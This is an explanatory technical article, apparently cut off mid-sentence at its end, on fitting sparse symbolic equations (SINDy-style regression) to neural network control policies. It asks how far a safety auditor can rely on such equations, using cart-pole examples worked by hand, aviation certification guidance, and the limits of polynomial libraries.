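# Sparse symbolic surrogates of neural control policies: how faithful they are and what a safety audit can conclude from them

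## What is a symbolic surrogate, and what would an auditor want from it?

A symbolic surrogate is an explicit formula that imitates a trained neural network. In control engineering, the network is a controller that takes measurements from a machine many times a second and returns commands for its motors. A short equation that returns nearly the same commands is much easier to inspect than the network, so an auditor (a regulator, certification engineer or anyone else outside the training team who must decide whether the controller may run) may want to study it instead. The auditor then needs to know when it is safe to apply conclusions about the equation to the network.

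### A cart, a pole and a network

A standard teaching example is a cart on a short track with a pole hinged to its top. Left alone, the pole falls over. The system's state at any instant is $s = (x, v, \theta, \omega)$, where $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, $\theta$ is the pole's angle from vertical, and $\omega$ is the rate at which that angle changes. The action is the horizontal force $u$ that the controller uses to push the cart left or right. A policy is a function that maps the state to the action, $u = \pi(s)$.

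Each push changes the state, and the new state determines the next push. Engineers call this a closed loop. It makes imitation harder because a small error in one push alters every state that follows.

A classical control engineer would derive the policy from the physics of the cart. Reinforcement learning finds one by trial and error. An algorithm tries out pushes, usually in simulation, collects a numerical reward for as long as the pole stays up, and adjusts the policy toward the pushes that earned more reward. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, notes that two training runs with the same reward can produce quite different behaviour, sometimes only because the random seed differed. So an auditor has to examine the particular network that will run, since a clean record for another network trained the same way is weak evidence about this one.

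A modest network for the cart would pass the four numbers through two layers of 64 units each and return one force. That takes 4,545 adjustable parameters. An auditor could print them all and recompute any action by hand, but no single parameter stands for anything like "push toward the lean". Each one affects the action at nearly every state, by an amount that depends on the others. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that makes learned robot policies capable also makes it hard to be confident in them.

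The usual methods of software review don't help much either. Aviation reviewers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why both practices fail for neural networks. Nobody can link a requirement to a weight that has no readable meaning. Since every input activates all the neurons to some degree, a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

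Now suppose someone records the network's actions at many states, draws up a candidate library (a list of functions of the state that a formula may use), and fits a weighted sum that keeps only a few of them. For the cart the result might be

$$\hat u = 20\,\theta + 4\,\omega + x + 2v,$$

with angles in radians, distances in metres and force in newtons. The coefficients are invented, but they would balance a typical small cart. An engineer can go through this in minutes. A lean of 0.1 radian to the right, about six degrees, calls for a push of 2 newtons to the right, which brings the cart back under the pole. The $x$ term looks like a mistake, since it pushes a cart that is already right of centre further right. It is correct. The extra push tips the pole to the left, and the cart then follows the pole back to the middle. Nobody could extract that piece of reasoning from a printout of 4,545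 weights.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

The formula describes the network only as far as the two agree, and "agree" covers several things.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the policy's, measured on a stated set of states. An auditor picks, say, ten thousand states, computes the policy's and the surrogate's force at each one, and summarises the residuals (the policy's action minus the surrogate's at the same state). The set of states is part of the result, because a fidelity figure for a cart wobbling gently near the centre of its track doesn't measure fidelity near the end of the track.

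A surrogate is faithful if what an auditor infers from it is also true of the policy. This depends on the auditor's question and, again, on the states. Imagine a network that matches the formula almost everywhere but pushes the wrong way when the cart is within ten centimetres of the right-hand stop and the pole leans hard. A well-balanced cart rarely goes there, so ten thousand states from ordinary running may include no such case, and measured fidelity will be very high. From the equation and this fidelity figure, an auditor could correctly conclude that the policy recovers from small leans near the centre, but would be wrong to conclude that it always pushes toward the lean.

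A surrogate with poor fidelity can still be useful to an auditor. For example, if its forces are 20% too weak at every state, its fidelity is poor, but it still gives the correct direction of every push. An auditor who needs only the direction can use it.

A surrogate can match a policy's outputs without matching its mechanism. Suppose $\omega$ stays close to $-2\theta$ while the pole recovers from a light knock. On those states $20\theta + 4\omega$ and $12\theta$ give nearly the same force, so an analyst who has only those states cannot tell whether the policy responds to angular velocity. If a gust leaves the pole falling outward with $\omega = 2\theta$, the first expression gives $28\theta$ while the second still gives $12\theta$.

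The network runs the state through 128 units and adds up the results. No short equation literally shares that mechanism, so strictly speaking the network computes neither expression. An auditor can reasonably ask only that the surrogate and the network respond alike when someone changes one input and holds the others fixed.

### What the audit is for

How much agreement is enough depends on what the auditor plans to do with the equation.

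Some auditors want to read the surrogate to learn what the policy responds to and in which direction. Modest numerical errors do little harm here, but the terms in the equation must match real dependences in the network, and a missing term must mean that the dependence is absent. With the cart 0.1 metres off centre, for example, the $x$ term contributes 0.1 newtons, against 2 newtons for a six-degree lean, and a fitting procedure that discards small coefficients could easily drop it. Fidelity would barely change, but a policy without that term does nothing to return the cart to the centre of the track, so a reader of the shortened equation would wrongly conclude that the network lets the cart drift.

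An auditor may instead want to predict what the controller will do under given conditions, for example from a start near the centre with a lean under five degrees. A surrogate whose terms misrepresent the controller's mechanism can still be used for this if its outputs are right on the relevant states. The difficulty is identifying those states, which depend on the prediction. Predicting the next push from a measured state requires accuracy only at that state, but predicting a whole run by putting the surrogate in the controller's place requires accuracy at every state the closed loop then visits, including those it reaches only because of the surrogate's earlier errors.

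Proof is the most demanding in one respect, since it allows no exceptions. El Mabsout describes a common form of safety requirement as a division of all states into a safe set and an unsafe set, which the system must never enter. For an oven the line might be 400 degrees Fahrenheit. For the cart it might be the end of the track, and the claim to prove is

$$s_t \notin U \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0 \text{ and every starting state } s_0 \in I,$$

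where $I$ holds the permitted starting states and $U$ the states in which the cart has hit the stop. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification, which seeks to prove that a system meets its specification, from falsification, which searches for a counterexample and offers no guarantee when it finds none. Testing a surrogate against the network on ten thousand states belongs, in spirit, with falsification. A proof about the equation says nothing about the network until someone has bounded the worst-case error, the largest residual anywhere in the region the argument covers. One bad corner is enough to sink it, however good the average.

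A surrogate can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. One with a guaranteed error below half a newton might support a proof even though its individual terms are misleading. Another might correctly show that the policy depends mostly on lean but be too inaccurate to predict a single run.

### What safety bodies ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with detail and timing that suit the person. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need more detailed explanations than pilots do. For these groups, the applicant must list who needs an explanation, describe what they need, and document the methods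 that meet that need.

At a minimum, EASA expects these explanations to strengthen the link between input and output, help detect residual bias, and support the absence of unintended behaviour. A symbolic surrogate does the first well, because it relates input to output in a one-line equation. But it can miss unintended behaviour. If the network does something odd that no weighted sum of the library's functions can reproduce, that behaviour stays in the residual and the equation shows no sign of it.

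The concept paper separates explanations of a whole model from explanations of a single output. Its illustrative methods for single outputs include local approximation, while an equation that covers the full operating range would explain the whole model. EASA's examples there come from image recognition and don't transfer to a controller with four inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues come closer by listing rule extraction from neural networks among the techniques that could meet the European requirements. They report that the US Federal Aviation Administration works case by case and will also want decisions that trace back to requirements and that people can understand or oversee.

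EASA also has guidance on surrogate models, but there the surrogate is a learned model that stands in for a computationally intensive physics simulation. With a symbolic surrogate, the learned model is the reference and an equation stands in for it. The reasoning still carries over fairly well. The applicant must record the reference model's accuracy so that the surrogate can be verified against it, and must identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty the surrogate introduces. If the surrogate completely replaces the reference, its accuracy should match the reference's credibility, or the applicant must compensate for the shortfall. EASA also warns that strong discontinuities and non-linearities make a surrogate hard to define properly. By that standard, an auditor who relies on an equation should state its error alongside any conclusions drawn from it.

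A good explanation does not replace the rest of the evidence. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for systematic checks on data, training and the finished model. It treats these checks as a prerequisite and calls explainability impractical without them.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask what documentation, audit access and test evidence they need, what they can review directly, and what needs independent assessment. It also proposes that an AI-based tool in an approved organisation may need no qualification of its own if someone verifies its outputs fully and independently. A tool that people rely on in safety-related work without such a check should be qualified in proportion to the risk. Whether a fitted equation counts as an AI-based tool is debatable, but the distinction is useful for surrogates.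 An auditor who uses the surrogate to find suspicious states and then runs the network on them has an independent check, which an auditor who signs off on the equation alone lacks.

None of this is settled law for a controller like the cart's. The 2024 concept paper deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue. EASA (2026) released a draft of that issue in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation to the scope. Binding rules are further off. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the first proposed regulations had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

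### From equations of motion to policies

Most of the surrogates discussed here use a method built for physics. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) in 2016 to recover equations of motion from recorded data. An extension soon added control inputs, so that the equations could describe a controlled machine. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy* (2022) brought the method into reinforcement learning, but used it to model the environment rather than the policy. *SINDy-RL* (2024) also fitted sparse formulas to trained policies.

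That step changes the problem in two ways. In physics, the analyst must regress on rates of change, which instruments rarely measure directly. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating those rates from noisy data among the method's main difficulties. This difficulty doesn't arise with a policy, because anyone with the network can compute its exact action at any state.

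Sparse regression assumes that a few terms govern the data. Li and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that most physical systems are like that; an ideal pendulum, for example, obeys a one-line equation. There is no comparable reason to expect a trained network to obey one, so how closely it does has to be tested by experiment. The early evidence is mixed. *SINDy-RL* reports a close match for a simulated swimming robot, but when the task was to reduce drag on a cylinder in a flow, the network cut drag by 8.7% and its surrogate by about 3.7%.

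## How does sparse regression turn a policy into an equation?

Sparse regression fits a weighted sum of library functions to a network's recorded actions. It is ordinary linear regression plus a rule that removes functions from the sum until only a few are left. The method takes a few lines of code, and a small enough problem can be solved on paper.

### Setting up the regression

Write the chosen states as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the network's actions at those states as the rows of a matrix $U$. For the cart, $U$ has a single column, because there is only one force. The analyst then draws up the candidate library $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_d$ and evaluates every function in it at every state. The results fill a matrix $\Theta(X)$ with one row per state and one column per function. The surrogate's predictions are

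$$\hat U = \Theta(X)\,\Xi,$$

where $\Xi$ holds the unknown coefficients. The functions may be as curved as the analyst likes. The coefficients only scale them before the sum, so least squares can solve for all of them at once, without the thousands of small adjustments that training a network takes.

SINDy uses the same regression with rates of change in the place of $U$. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) spells out the swap: put any quantity of interest where the derivatives were, and leave the library and the regression alone. Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues (2025), in *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the SINDy-RL work, put a trained policy's actions there. Their objective is

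$$\Xi^* = \arg\min_{\Xi}\ \|U - \Theta(X)\,\Xi\|_F^2 + \mathcal R(\Xi).$$

The first part is the sum of squared residuals over all the states and actions. The second, $\mathcal R$, is a penalty that favours formulas with few terms. The simplest such penalty is the number of non-zero coefficients, but minimising the objective exactly with this penalty can require comparing every subset of the library, and a library of 55 functions has about 36 quadrillion subsets.

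Sequential thresholding gets around the search. Li and colleagues describe the original version, which goes like this:

1. Fit all the coefficients by least squares.
2. Delete every function whose coefficient is smaller in size than a threshold $\lambda$.
3. Refit the functions that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no coefficient falls below $\lambda$.

Every round except the last deletes at least one function, so the loop always ends. But it never restores a deleted function, so it may not find the best subset. Setting $\lambda$ too high deletes necessary terms, while setting it too low leaves spurious ones in the formula.

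The lasso, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, is another way to solve the same problem. *PySINDy* (de Silva, Champion and colleagues, 2020) describes a Python package that accepts the lasso and several alternatives but uses sequential thresholding by default, partly because that method has a single setting that is easy to interpret. The setting's role in the arithmetic is clear, but what it means for a controller is less obvious.

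### A fit by hand

Suppose a trained network controls a cart on a track. It takes only the cart's distance $x$ from a mark, in metres, and returns a force $u$, in newtons, that pushes the cart back toward the mark. An analyst runs the network at five positions.

| $x$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 2.2 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | −2.2 |

With the library $x, x^2, x^3$, the matrix $\Theta(X)$ has five rows, of which the last is $(2, 4, 8)$. Least squares amounts to solving $\Theta^T\Theta\,\xi = \Theta^T U$, which here is

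$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0&34\\0&34&0\\34&0&130\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\xi_1\\ \xi_2\\ \xi_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-10.7\\0\\-37.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle row gives $\xi_2 = 0$. The other two give $\xi_1 = -0.90$ and $\xi_3 = -0.05$, so

$$\hat u = -0.90\,x - 0.05\,x^3,$$

which matches all five forces exactly.

Now set $\lambda = 0.1$. The coefficients of $x^2$ and $x^3$ both fall below it, and only $x$ stays in the library. Refitting means solving $10\,\xi_1 = -10.7$, which gives

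$$\hat u = -1.07\,x.$$

That coefficient clears the threshold, so the loop stops. The slope has steepened from 0.90 to 1.07 because the linear term now fits part of the force that the cubic term fitted before. The residuals are 0.12 newtons at $x = 1$ and −0.06 at $x = 2$, with opposite signs on the other side of the mark. The one-term equation still accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the five forces, and most analysts would accept it.

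But the deleted term was not small everywhere. It contributed −0.4 newtons at $x = 2$, nearly a fifth of the total force, and would contribute −3.2 newtons at $x = 4$. If the network still follows the cubic at $x = 4$, it pushes with 6.8 newtons, while the surrogate predicts 4.28.

The last step of the procedure, validation on states that the fit did not use, would catch this problem only if those states came from a longer stretch of track than the fitted ones. At $x = 1.5$ the cubic and the surrogate differ by 0.09 newtons, about the same as on the fitted states, so the surrogate would pass validation on the same stretch. At $x = 3$ they differ by 0.84 newtons.

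### What the threshold actually compares

Which terms the threshold deletes also depends on the units. Analysts often divide each measurement by its largest value before fitting, which here means working with $z = x/2$. The full equation becomes $-1.8\,z - 0.4\,z^3$, and a threshold of 0.1 now keeps the cubic term. With $x$ in centimetres, the coefficients are −0.009 and −0.00000005, so the same threshold deletes both terms and the surrogate's output is always zero. The same network, five states and $\lambda$ therefore produce three different equations, depending on how $x$ is scaled.

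Li and colleagues recommend normalising the columns of $\Theta(X)$ when the functions differ a lot in magnitude. One way is to divide each column by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The columns for $x$ and $x^3$ have lengths of about 3.16 and 11.4, so the coefficients become −2.85 and −0.57. These coefficients no longer depend on the units of $x$, and the cubic term stays in the equation.

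Even after normalising, which terms are deleted depends on the range of states sampled. If the analyst had run the network at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 instead, the cubic term's normalised coefficient would be −0.07, and the threshold would delete it again. A deleted term therefore contributed little on the sampled states, but it could matter elsewhere. To check, an auditor should ask for the coefficient it had before deletion and calculate the largest action it could contribute anywhere in the operating range. For a track of four metres either side, that is 3.2 newtons.

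### Near-duplicate columns and ridge regression

Over the five states, the columns for $x$ and $x^3$ have a correlation of 0.94. An $x^5$ column would have a correlation above 0.99 with $x^3$. When columns are nearly duplicates, different sets of coefficients fit almost equally well, and a small change in the data can change which set the regression returns. Large polynomial libraries contain many such columns. De Silva and colleagues advise starting with linear terms and adding quadratic and cubic ones only if they are needed for a good fit.

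In the extreme case the columns coincide. At the states −1, 0 and 1, $x$ and $x^3$ take the same values, so any two coefficients that add up to −0.95 fit perfectly and least squares has no unique answer. Ridge regression supplies one by adding a penalty on the squared coefficients:

$$\min_{\Xi}\ \|U - \Theta(X)\,\Xi\|_F^2 + \alpha\,\|\Xi\|_F^2 .$$

With a very small $\alpha$, ridge regression splits the weight evenly, giving each term a coefficient of −0.475. The coefficients are now stable, but the equation is wrong away from the data. At $x = 2$ it gives −4.75 newtons, more than twice the network's −2.2. The analyst needs data from more states to find the right coefficients.

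*SINDy-RL* combines the two ideas by using ridge regression for each fit in the thresholding loop, so the penalty affects which terms survive. On the five-state example, $\alpha = 1$, which is heavy for so little data, gives coefficients of −0.49 for $x$ and −0.16 for $x^3$, and the cubic term clears the threshold that deleted it before. The package that de Silva and colleagues describe then refits the surviving terms without the penalty, to undo the pull toward zero. Here that refit returns −0.90 and −0.05, the equation that fits exactly. The penalty happened to keep a real term in this example, but on another problem it could just as easily keep a spurious one, so anyone reporting a sparse surrogate should give $\alpha$ as well as $\lambda$.

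### Fitting many equations instead of one

Fitting an ensemble of equations shows how much the coefficients depend on the particular states in the data, which a single fit cannot show. The analyst draws many random samples from the data, leaves out a few library functions at random each time, fits an equation to each sample, and combines the equations by taking the mean or median of each coefficient.

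The choice between mean and median affects how sparse the combined equation is. Suppose an ensemble has three equations for the cart. Two keep the cubic term and have coefficients −0.90 and −0.05, and the third, whose library lacked that term, has −1.07 and 0. The median is −0.90 and −0.05, the same as the first two equations, while the mean is −0.96 and −0.03. If two of the three had lacked the cubic term, the median would drop it, but the mean would keep it with a small coefficient. In general, the mean drops a term only when every equation in the ensemble has dropped it.

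The spread between members also gives a rough uncertainty at any state. Because the surrogate is linear in its coefficients, Zolman and colleagues can compute the variance directly, without evaluating every member:

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat u(s)] = \Theta(s)\,\operatorname{Cov}(\xi)\,\Theta(s)^T .$$

Here $\operatorname{Cov}(\xi)$ is the covariance of the coefficients across the ensemble. For the three equations above, the standard deviation of the force is 0.07 newtons at $x = 1$ and about 1.5 newtons at $x = 4$. An auditor could therefore tell from the ensemble that the data do not determine the force at $x = 4$ metres.

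The variance would not always reveal such an error. If all three members had lost the cubic term, they would agree perfectly at $x = 4$ and all be 2.5 newtons off. The variance measures only how much the fits differ from one another, so the auditor has to run the network to learn how far they are from it.

### Why a policy is not a physical law

An analyst can run a policy network at will and get exact outputs, which is a great advantage, and one also used in fitting formulas to other kinds of trained network. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) first trains a network on recorded motion, then samples fresh data from it for the symbolic fit, because the network's output is smooth and the original recordings may be noisy or sparse. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable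 Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, built a SINDy-based procedure to extract formulas from a network model of a six-joint industrial robot. The formulas kept high predictive accuracy and took less computation to evaluate.

Because the policy's outputs are exact, any residual is a real difference between the network's behavior and the equation. In a physics experiment, a gap between equation and data could also come from sensor noise.

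Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy that picks its action at random from a distribution, so that the controller keeps exploring. Zolman and colleagues fit the surrogate to the average action at each state, which anyone with access to the network's outputs can get exactly. The surrogate therefore doesn't show how widely the actions vary around that average. If the controller will still pick actions at random when it runs, an auditor has to examine that variation separately.

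Unlike in physics, we have no good reason to expect a short formula for a policy, but Zolman and colleagues offer two considerations in favour of one. Earlier researchers had found that linear policies can compete with deep networks on some control tasks, so even a complicated task may have a simple controller. Others had used Taylor expansions to approximate neural networks by polynomials, with robust enough results.

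Neither point fully justifies assuming sparsity. A task can have a simple solution that a particular network didn't find, because training rewards the network for keeping the pole up, not for doing so with a short formula. (If a simple controller exists, one can also train it directly, with no network to imitate, as in *SD-DPC* (2026).) The Taylor argument supports using polynomials but not keeping only a few terms, since a Taylor series can easily need every term up to the chosen degree.

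According to de Silva and colleagues, when the sparsity assumption fails, a SINDy model of dynamics usually has many active terms, often with weights of very different sizes, yet still fits poorly. An analyst who sees this pattern in a surrogate policy should suspect the library of candidate functions before adjusting the threshold.

An analyst who can query the network at any state must also choose which states to sample. Suppose again that the network follows $-0.90\,x - 0.05\,x^3$, and that the analyst wants the best linear surrogate. Fitted on the states −1, 0 and 1, the slope is −0.95. On whole metres from −2 to 2 it is −1.07, and on whole metres from −4 to 4 it is −1.49. Each slope is the correct least-squares answer for its own set of states. A surrogate with too few terms cannot match the network everywhere, so it fits regions with many samples more accurately than regions with few.

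Zolman and colleagues sample states from runs of the controlled system rather than from a dense grid over all possible states. A grid includes combinations that are physically impossible or that the controlled system never reaches, and fitting these makes the equation less accurate on the states the system does reach. Because a good controller keeps the system in a narrow set of states most of the time, they also sample points near each run. They took this idea from a control method that keeps a system inside a tube around its planned path.

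### The swing-up experiment

The 2024 preprint *SINDy-RL* gives the most detailed account of this process on a real network. Its test task is a harder version of the cart and pole, in which the pole starts hanging straight down and the controller has to swing it up and then balance it. The controller chooses a force 100 times a second for ten seconds. The network receives five numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angular velocity, and the sine and cosine of the pole's angle. Using the sine and cosine avoids the jump in the angle from 360 degrees back to zero.

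The network has two layers of 64 units and 4,674 parameters. The library contains the monomials in five variables up to the third degree (5 linear, 15 quadratic and 35 cubic), so the surrogate has at most 55 coefficients, about one for every 85 parameters in the network. The reduction looks similar on another task in the journal version, where the controller rotates three cylinders to calm the flow behind them. There, a quadratic library with 66 elements replaces a network with more than 5,000 parameters.

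To choose the states for the swing-up task, the researchers compared six sampling methods, which come down to three sources of states with two variants each:

| Source of states | Plain version | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| A grid over the range of the collected data | All grid points | Points moved so that sine and cosine are consistent with a real angle |
| Runs simulated in a learned model of the cart | States as simulated | States with random noise added |
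| Earlier runs in the full simulator | States as recorded | States with random noise added |

For each method, they ran the network at the resulting states and fitted ensembles of cubic surrogates with a range of thresholds and ridge penalties. They kept the ensemble with the lowest validation error, then let the surrogate control the cart from 15 random starts.

Runs in the learned model greatly improved the surrogate's performance without further use of the full simulator. A small amount of added noise did no harm. An approximate model of the cart is good enough here because it only supplies the states, and the network itself still computes the action at each one. Errors in the model can therefore shift the sampled states slightly without making the recorded actions wrong.

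The main experiment used this source with noise, with 5,000 states from simulated runs of up to 500 steps and an ensemble of 20 members. The researchers also adjusted the target, because the simulator cuts off any force beyond the motor's limit, and this creates a corner that a cubic cannot follow. They found it sometimes better to fit the network's output under a looser limit, between −5 and 5, and to apply the real limit only when the surrogate runs.

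From 15 slightly different starting positions, the surrogate's returns (the total reward over a run) were higher than the network's, with medians within about 1% of each other. Plots of force against angle and angular velocity look much alike for the two controllers. But return only measures how well the task went, and two controllers can do equally well while applying different forces. In another test, the surrogate of a network that had trained for too long did clearly better than the network itself.

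According to the paper, the policies "did not end up being sparse", although the search over thresholds encouraged sparsity, and mean coefficients predicted more robustly than medians. The procedure therefore found a good cubic polynomial that kept most of its terms. The reduction from 4,674 numbers to 55 came from the choice of library, with little contribution from thresholding.

Two features of the method probably kept so many terms in the equation. First, averaging the ensemble keeps any term that survives in even one of its 20 members. Second, the method selects equations by validation error. In physics, this favours short equations, because an unnecessary term fits the noise in the training data and then does badly on new data. Here the network's outputs contain no noise, and 5,000 states are plenty for fitting 55 coefficients, so an extra term nearly always lowers the validation error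 a little. An analyst who wants a short formula from clean data has to accept a somewhat larger error.

For an audit, this matters more than the 1%. According to the preprint, the polynomial is far more interpretable than the network even with all 55 coefficients. That is true for some purposes. An engineer can differentiate the polynomial to see how sensitive the force is to each measurement, or compute its largest value over a region. But a person can't read it in a few minutes and explain it to a colleague, as they could with the four-term equation for balancing the cart. And because nearly every term is present, an auditor can no longer learn anything from which terms are missing.

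### Searching over forms instead

Sparse regression only selects from the listed functions and fits a weight to each one it keeps. Genetic symbolic regression also searches over the form of the equation. It starts with a population of random formulas built from variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. It scores each formula on the data, then mutates and recombines the better ones to make the next generation.

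*SymTorch* (2026), a toolkit for replacing parts of a neural network with formulas, uses a search program of this kind called PySR. PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting the nodes in its tree, which has an operation at each branching point and a variable or constant at each tip. The formula $-1.07\,x$ has three nodes, and the exact answer for the hand-worked example, written as $x\,(-0.9 - 0.05\,x\,x)$, has nine. PySR returns a range of equations that trade accuracy against complexity, so an analyst would see both formulas and could decide whether removing an average error of 0.08 newtons is worth six more nodes. With sequential thresholding, the analyst has to rerun the fit at several values of $\lambda$ to get a comparable list.

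The space of possible formulas is enormous, and *SINDy-RL* notes that a genetic search must propose and test many generations of candidates without gradients to guide it, which can take a prohibitive amount of computation. A sparse regression on a few thousand states takes a moment. It also gives the same equation when rerun on the same data with the same settings, which makes it easier to check someone else's audit. A genetic search depends on random choices, so it may return a different formula each time.

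In return, a genetic search can compose functions, putting one inside another. *SINDy-KANs* (2026) uses the example $\sin(x + y^2)$. A genetic search can build this from a sine, a sum and a square. Sparse regression can return it exactly only if the analyst put that exact function in the library, and a library covering every such combination would soon be too large to fit.

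## What can a candidate library express?

A sparse surrogate can only combine functions from the analyst's candidate library, so the choice of library limits how closely the surrogate can approximate the network, whatever data the analyst collects.

### What least squares discards

Suppose an analyst has recorded the network's force at 5,000 states. Those 5,000 numbers are the coordinates of one point in a space with 5,000 dimensions. Each column of $\Theta(X)$ is a direction in the same space, and the weighted sums of the columns fill a flat region called the span of the library. Least squares picks the point of the span that lies closest to the recorded forces. The line from that point to the forces meets the span at a right angle, which in symbols means

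$$\Theta^T\,(U - \Theta\,\Xi) = 0.$$

This is the equation from the five-position example, rearranged. The operation is a projection that splits the policy's actions into a part inside the span, which becomes the equation, and a part at right angles to the span, which stays in the residual. Sampling more states from the same range measures both parts more precisely but moves nothing from one to the other. Thresholding deletes functions, which shrinks the span and leaves more in the residual.

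Take a network that controls a cart within a metre of a mark and follows

$$u = 0.5\,x - 7\,x^3 + 6.3\,x^5.$$

The analyst's library stops at $x^3$. With plenty of states spread evenly along the track, the best cubic is $\hat u = -x$, which describes a controller that pushes the cart back toward the mark from every position. The network, however, pushes the cart gently away from the mark when it is within 28 centimetres. A million more states would give $-x$ again, because the difference between the network's formula and $-x$ is orthogonal to every cubic on this stretch of track. The fitted coefficient of $x$ has the wrong sign even though the library contains $x$.

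The surrogate's $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the network's actions that it explains) is 0.85 here, so the analyst can tell that something is missing but can't identify it from the equation.

### A controller that switches

Some controllers only ever apply full command in one direction or the other. Engineers call this bang-bang control. The simplest case is $u = \operatorname{sign}(x)$ on the interval from −1 to 1, which gives −1 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$. By symmetry the best cubic has only odd terms, $a\,x + b\,x^3$, and the right-angle condition gives two equations:

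$$\tfrac13 a + \tfrac15 b = \tfrac12, \qquad \tfrac15 a + \tfrac17 b = \tfrac14.$$

The solution is

$$\hat u = 2.8125\,x - 2.1875\,x^3,$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.86. Many analysts would call that a decent fit, but the individual commands are poor.

| $x$ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best cubic | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 0.625 |

The cubic's output is far too small in magnitude near the switch, too large in the middle of the sampled interval, and drops off towards the end. Just outside the interval, beyond $x = 1.13$, it has the wrong sign.

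Raising the degree improves the fit slowly. The $R^2$ is 0.90 at degree 5 and 0.94 at degree 9, and doesn't reach 0.99 until about degree 63. The worst-case error never falls below 1, which the formula $\hat u = 0$, a controller that does nothing, already achieves. A continuous function has nearly the same value just left and just right of zero, but the policy's commands there differ by 2, so the function must be off by at least 1 on one side.

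Sampling states from real runs can make the surrogate less accurate away from the switching point. A switching controller tends to hold the system close to that point, so recorded states cluster there. If they all lie within 0.1 of zero, the best cubic becomes $28.125\,x - 2187.5\,x^3$. Its $R^2$ on those states is still 0.86, but at $x = 1$ it returns −2,159, which the actuator's limits clip to a full command in the wrong direction.

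A standard neural network is continuous, so it can't jump, but it can climb from −1 to 1 over a very short distance. A polynomial of degree $n$ that stays between −1 and 1 on this interval can't be steeper than $n$ at the midpoint, so matching a network with a slope of 50 there takes a polynomial of about degree 50.

### The cylinder

This happened to one of the networks in *SINDy-RL*, the one whose surrogate reduced drag by about 3.7%, compared with 8.7% for the network itself. In that task, the controller rotates a cylinder in a simulated fluid flow. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the lift on the cylinder and the lift's rate of change, and outputs a rotation command between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$.

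The network learned an almost pure switching law. Plotted over the two inputs, its commands form two large regions of full rotation, one in each direction, with a thin curved strip between them where the command passes through zero. The cubic surrogate reproduced the two regions but made the strip too wide, so it rotated the cylinder only weakly in too many states. It lost more than half of the drag reduction.

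The library may not be the only cause of the loss. The researchers sampled mostly inside the loop of states that the controlled flow settles into, and in the full simulation both controllers left that region. The surrogate entered states where the predictions of its ensemble members diverged, and then had difficulty returning to the loop. *SINDy-RL* suggests that better sampling could bring the surrogate closer to the network. It might, but a cubic would still have had too wide a strip, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss came from each cause.

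Reinforcement learning is likely to find switching laws in other tasks too. The reward here counted only drag and did not penalize effort. When effort is not penalized and commands are bounded, one of the two extreme commands is often the best choice.

### Kinks

A kink is milder than a jump. The function is continuous but its slope changes suddenly, as $|x|$ does at zero. Controllers have many of them. Any limit on an actuator makes two, since cutting a command $v$ off at −1 and 1 is the same as computing

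$$\operatorname{clip}(v) = \tfrac12\big(|v+1| - |v-1|\big).$$

Many networks also use units that return zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, and each unit adds a kink.

De Silva and colleagues recommend polynomials as the default library because smooth functions have Taylor series that converge quickly. For example, $x - x^3/6$ stays within 0.009 of $\sin x$ on the interval from −1 to 1. For $|x|$, the best cubic has a worst-case error of 0.125 on the same interval. The smallest possible worst-case error for $|x|$ is roughly 0.28 divided by the degree, so reducing it to 0.01 takes a polynomial of about degree 28. This error goes to zero as the degree increases, unlike the error at a jump.

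### How fast the library grows

Raising the degree is cheap with one input and soon becomes impossible with many. The number of monomials in $n$ inputs up to degree $d$, counting the constant, is

$$\binom{n+d}{d}.$$

| Inputs | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 56 | 252 |
| 17 | 1,140 | 26,334 |
| 60 | 39,711 | 8,259,888 |

The swing-up cart has five inputs, and its library of 55 functions was the full cubic library without the constant. Simulated walking robots commonly have 17 inputs, and they have several motors, each of which needs its own column of coefficients. At 60 inputs, the surrogate is no longer smaller than the network. A network with 60 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 8,129 parameters, about a fifth of the number of coefficients in a full cubic. Extending the degree-63 polynomial from the switching example to five inputs would require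 more than ten million functions.

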